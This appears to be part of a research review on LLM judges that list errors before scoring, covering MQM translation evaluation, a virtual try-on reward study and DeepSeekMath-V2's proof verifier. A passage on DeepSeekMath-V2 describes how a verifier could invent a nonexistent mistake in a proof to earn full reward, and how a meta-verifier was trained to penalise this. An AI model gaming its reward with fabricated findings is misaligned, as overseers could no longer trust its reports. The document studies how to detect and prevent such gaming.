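The formula can still hide an injected error, because a translation with five major errors already scores −25 and a sixth can't lower it. The judge may also misjudge severity. The prompt in *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) defines major errors as ones that disrupt the flow of the text, and minor errors as ones that neither disrupt the flow nor hinder comprehension. "Tuesday" reads smoothly and is easy to understand, so a judge that applied these definitions literally could call it minor and deduct one point. Fernandes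 and colleagues' prompt is safer for injected falsehoods because it counts any real translation error as major and keeps "minor" for small imperfections and matters of opinion.

### Better rankings, smaller gains on single sentences

The first model judges of this kind developed from GEMBA, a method that asked GPT models for a single score. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), which introduced GEMBA, suggested that prompts based on MQM might improve it. Three groups tried this the same year, including Lu, Qiu and colleagues in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

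| Method | Judges | What the prompt asks for | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Analysis Prompting | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | A list of major and minor errors, after one worked example; then, in a second request, a count of each | Minor 1, major adjustable |
| AutoMQM (Fernandes and colleagues) | Two PaLM-2 models | The words, severity and type of each error, after several worked examples | Major 5, minor 1 |
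| GEMBA-MQM | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo | The type and severity of each error, or "no-error", after three fixed examples | Critical 25, major 5, minor 1 |

The researchers compared the judges with human MQM annotations in two ways. First, they averaged each translation system's scores and counted the pairs of systems that the judge ranked in the same order as people did. Second, they compared different translations of the same sentence and gave the judge credit for the right order or a correct tie, so guessing would score about 33%. The next table gives the results for Error Analysis Prompting when the judges had a reference translation. The sentence figures are averages over three language pairs.

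| Judge | Systems, score only | Systems, errors listed | Sentences, score only | Sentences, errors listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 74.1% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 52.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.7% | 84.0% | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 53.3% |

Having the judge list errors first raised system accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points, but sentence accuracy by only 1 to 3. Averaging probably explains much of the difference. A system's score is an average over about 2,000 sentences, so if the judge misses an error in one sentence and invents one in another, the mistakes largely cancel. If the mistakes are independent, averaging makes their effect about 45 times smaller (the square root of 2,000). Tests with injected errors measure accuracy on individual answers, so the sentence figures are a better guide to how listing errors would affect accuracy there.

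The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the score-only prompt contained no worked example. However, Fernandes and colleagues found that examples almost never helped a judge that only gave scores. Their PaLM-2 judge never gave a score of 79 without examples, but when the prompt included a single example with that score, 79 became one of its most common answers. When the judge had to mark errors, performance mostly improved with up to four examples.

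Listing errors also seems to require a capable model. With the larger PaLM-2 model, Unicorn, listing errors raised the correlation with human scores for single Chinese-to-English sentences from 0.25 to 0.43 without a reference and from 0.35 to 0.44 with one. The smaller model, Bison, improved in some conditions and got worse in others. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of listing errors because they come from the best-performing of many sets of examples.

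Some of the improvement may have come from finer scores rather than from noticing more errors. When Fernandes and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, the PaLM models nearly always chose one of a few values, such as 50, 90 or 95. Scores calculated from error lists varied much more. With so few values, as with a coarse scale, a small injected error may not change the score.

The gain was less clear for GPT-4. On the 2022 test set, it ordered 89.4% of system pairs correctly when it marked errors, while two score-only versions reached 89.8% and 87.6%. On a new test set in 2023, GEMBA-MQM came first at ranking systems, with 96.5%, but placed only in the third group on a broader measure that gave half its weight to single sentences. Kocmi and Federmann question that measure, partly because a few unusual systems can distort the correlations it uses. Current models are far stronger than any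 of these judges, so the gains from 2023 may not carry over.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, listing errors first improved accuracy only when the errors were counted in a separate step. When they asked for an itemised list and the error counts in one request, Llama 2's system accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 74.1% with no list. Splitting the task into two requests raised it to 85.4%. Mixtral showed the same pattern, with 60.2% for one request, 69.7% for no list and 84.0% for two requests. Lu and colleagues suggest that a judge with one task at a time is less likely to miscount. A simple program that counted the listed errors worked about as well as the second request, without another call to the model. It also prevents the problem found in FBI, where a judge could name an error and then leave the score unchanged.

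### When the list is less reliable than the score

When a fixed formula computes the score from the list of errors, the score is only as stable as the list. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Fail* that this instability could ruin the method. They studied virtual try-on, in which an image model edits a photograph of a person to show them wearing a different garment. GPT-5 mini judged the images, and its scores were the reward for training the image model. The errors occurred naturally in images, so the finding is only indirect evidence about injected errors in text.

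The researchers tried two kinds of error counting. In the explicit version, the judge listed each error as minor or major, and a formula with fixed weights calculated the score. In the implicit version, the judge counted errors silently and gave a score for each of five aspects, such as garment shape and lighting, with a short summary of the errors. The table shows the weighted error count per image that GPT-5 later found, so lower is better. The columns separate garments photographed flat from garments photographed on a model.

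| Reward during training | Flat garment | Garment on a model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Generated rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Explicit error list | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Training with explicit lists did not improve results on flat garments and worsened them on the others. Implicit counting did best, but only slightly better than an overall score.

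One group of eight images, for a brown tulle dress with long sleeves, shows what went wrong. The judge listed no errors for an image without the sleeves, so it got a perfect 1.0. An image with the correct sleeves got 0.87 because the judge listed two small faults, a flattened skirt and a visible seam. Another of the best images got 0.31, with eleven listed errors. The lists in this group ranged from 0 to 17 errors.

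Ikezogwo and colleagues blame inconsistent lists, in which the judge can count one fault several times under different names. A distorted waist might be one error in one list and three in the next. This may affect translation judges less because they mark particular words in a short text, which limits how often they can count the same fault. The comparison doesn't show that writing down errors is harmful in itself, since the implicit judge also wrote a summary. But that judge could set its own penalties, and it was instructed to reduce the score towards zero for catastrophic faults such as the wrong type of garment.

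If the judge's error lists are unstable, its scores may not show that it found an injected error. Suppose it correctly marks "Tuesday" as a major error in the flawed notice but invents a different major error in the clean one. Both notices lose five points, so a researcher who looks for a lower score on the flawed notice records a miss.

### Do judges invent errors to fill the list?

A judge asked to list errors may report some that aren't there. Kocmi and Federmann describe a judge that marked "euros" as a currency error in "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation of a Czech sentence. They guess that it did so because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. The prompt included an error category for local conventions such as currencies and dates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of all the errors it reported across 15 languages in that category.

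Removing the category moved about half of these errors to other categories and eliminated the rest. The change made GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.7 points more accurate at ranking systems that translated between English and Czech or German, but slightly less accurate over all 15 languages. On the 2022 test set, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 86.5%. Some of the errors in the category must have been useful, or the model must have invented errors about equally often for all systems, which would have done little harm to the rankings.

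Translation data doesn't clearly show how often judges invent errors. Lu, Ding and colleagues tested eight open models and found that only 9% to 21% of the words a judge marked were inside errors that human annotators had marked. The judges didn't necessarily invent the rest, because human annotators overlook some errors and judges often mark too many words around a real one. PaLM-2 Unicorn, for example, marked about five words per error, while people marked about two. The extra words don't affect the score, because the formula counts errors, not words.

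The false-alarm results from earlier experiments are mixed. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo penalised more harmless changes when it had to explain its scores, and Li and colleagues' judges reported errors in dialogues that had none. Ghafouri's judges, however, raised far fewer false alarms when they examined every step, so a thorough search for errors doesn't have to cause many. But they also had much more information in that condition, so they had less need to guess.

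The simplest safeguard is to tell the judge that there may be no errors. GEMBA-MQM's prompt does this by including "no-error" among the categories, yet the judge still flagged "euros". A later version of the prompt, in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), also tells the judge to leave out passages that contain no errors. No reported results compare false-alarm rates with and without either instruction, so their effects are unknown. Telling the judge that it may report nothing could also make it miss real errors. At one stage of the try-on training, the explicit judge listed no errors for 24.5% of images and as many as 26 for others, and the example of the dress without sleeves shows that an empty list can be wrong.

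### Checking each listed error

A second pass can test the listed errors one by one. In *MQM-APE*, the judge lists the errors in a translation, then corrects each one separately. It compares each corrected version with the original, presenting the two in both orders, and drops any error whose correction doesn't improve the translation. If the judge marks "euros" as an error, for example, it keeps that error only if the sentence is better with the word corrected.

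Filtering raised average sentence accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.5 points across the eight models. It raised the share of marked words that matched human annotations by 0.2 to 1.4 points, so most of the disagreement with people remained. The same model listed the errors, corrected them and made the comparison, and a model that wrongly marks something as an error may well rate its own correction as better. The filter also can't recover errors that the first pass missed, and the researchers did not measure how many real errors it removed.

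Ikezogwo and colleagues designed a second pass that can add errors to the judge's list as well as remove them. The judge lists errors for several images, a program merges the lists, and the judge then checks each image against the merged list. If it noticed missing sleeves in one image, it then looks for them in the others. They used this procedure to measure image quality, not as a reward. In a small study with 25 groups of eight images, it picked people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for an overall score or a rubric. A developer could do the same with several answers to one question. But in an injected-error test, merging the lists for the clean and flawed answers would make the task easier, much as side-by-side comparison does.

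The most thorough check comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge proofs without a reference. This verifier first summarises the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Its initial reward depended on how close its score came to an expert's:

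reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that the reply had the right format. This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0 because of a gap in its third step, the verifier could invent a mistake in the fifth, give a 0 and collect the full reward.

The researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a problem lowered the verifier's reward even when its score was right. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

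That figure comes from the same meta-verifier that the verifier was trained to satisfy, so it may overstate the improvement. Better analyses make a judge's reasons more trustworthy, but in this case the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Shao and colleagues did not train a version that scored proofs without listing problems first, and they did not inject errors, so the experiment can't show how much the listing contributed.

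Checking the reported errors can help more when the judge reads each answer several times, because repeated readings find more real errors but also produce more invented ones. Suppose one reading reports a real problem in 30% of flawed proofs and an invented one in 5% of sound proofs. Suppose also that a check confirms 90% of real problems and 10% of invented ones, that all readings and checks are independent, and that one confirmed problem is enough to flag a proof.

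| Procedure | Flawed proofs flagged | Sound proofs flagged | Net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| Eight readings | 94% | 34% | 61 |
| Eight readings, each problem checked | 92% | 4% | 88 |

Real readings are not independent, since a judge that misunderstands a step once will often misunderstand it again. The calculation still shows why Shao and colleagues combined repeated readings with checks of the reported problems. They had the verifier analyse each new proof several times, checked each reported problem several times, and accepted a low score only if majority votes among the checks confirmed enough of the analyses. If no analysis found a real problem, they counted the proof as correct. They sent unclear cases to a person or dropped them from the data set. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report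 that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. They argue that the approach works because confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one.

The competition results are weaker evidence of few false alarms than they seem, because the system selected proofs that the verifier passed. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 of the verifier's readings, but the system kept revising its proofs for up to 16 rounds and stopped as soon as one passed all 64. Measuring the false-alarm rate fairly would require correct proofs that the verifier had no part in choosing.

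Asking a judge to list errors makes its false-alarm rate easy to measure, because any error it lists in a clean answer is a false alarm. Researchers can also check whether the list for the flawed answer includes the injected error, so that the judge gets no credit for lowering the score without finding it. To isolate the effect of listing, they could give the same judge the same answers and worked examples under three prompts: one that asks only for a score, one that asks for a list and a score, and one that asks for a list from which a program calculates the score.
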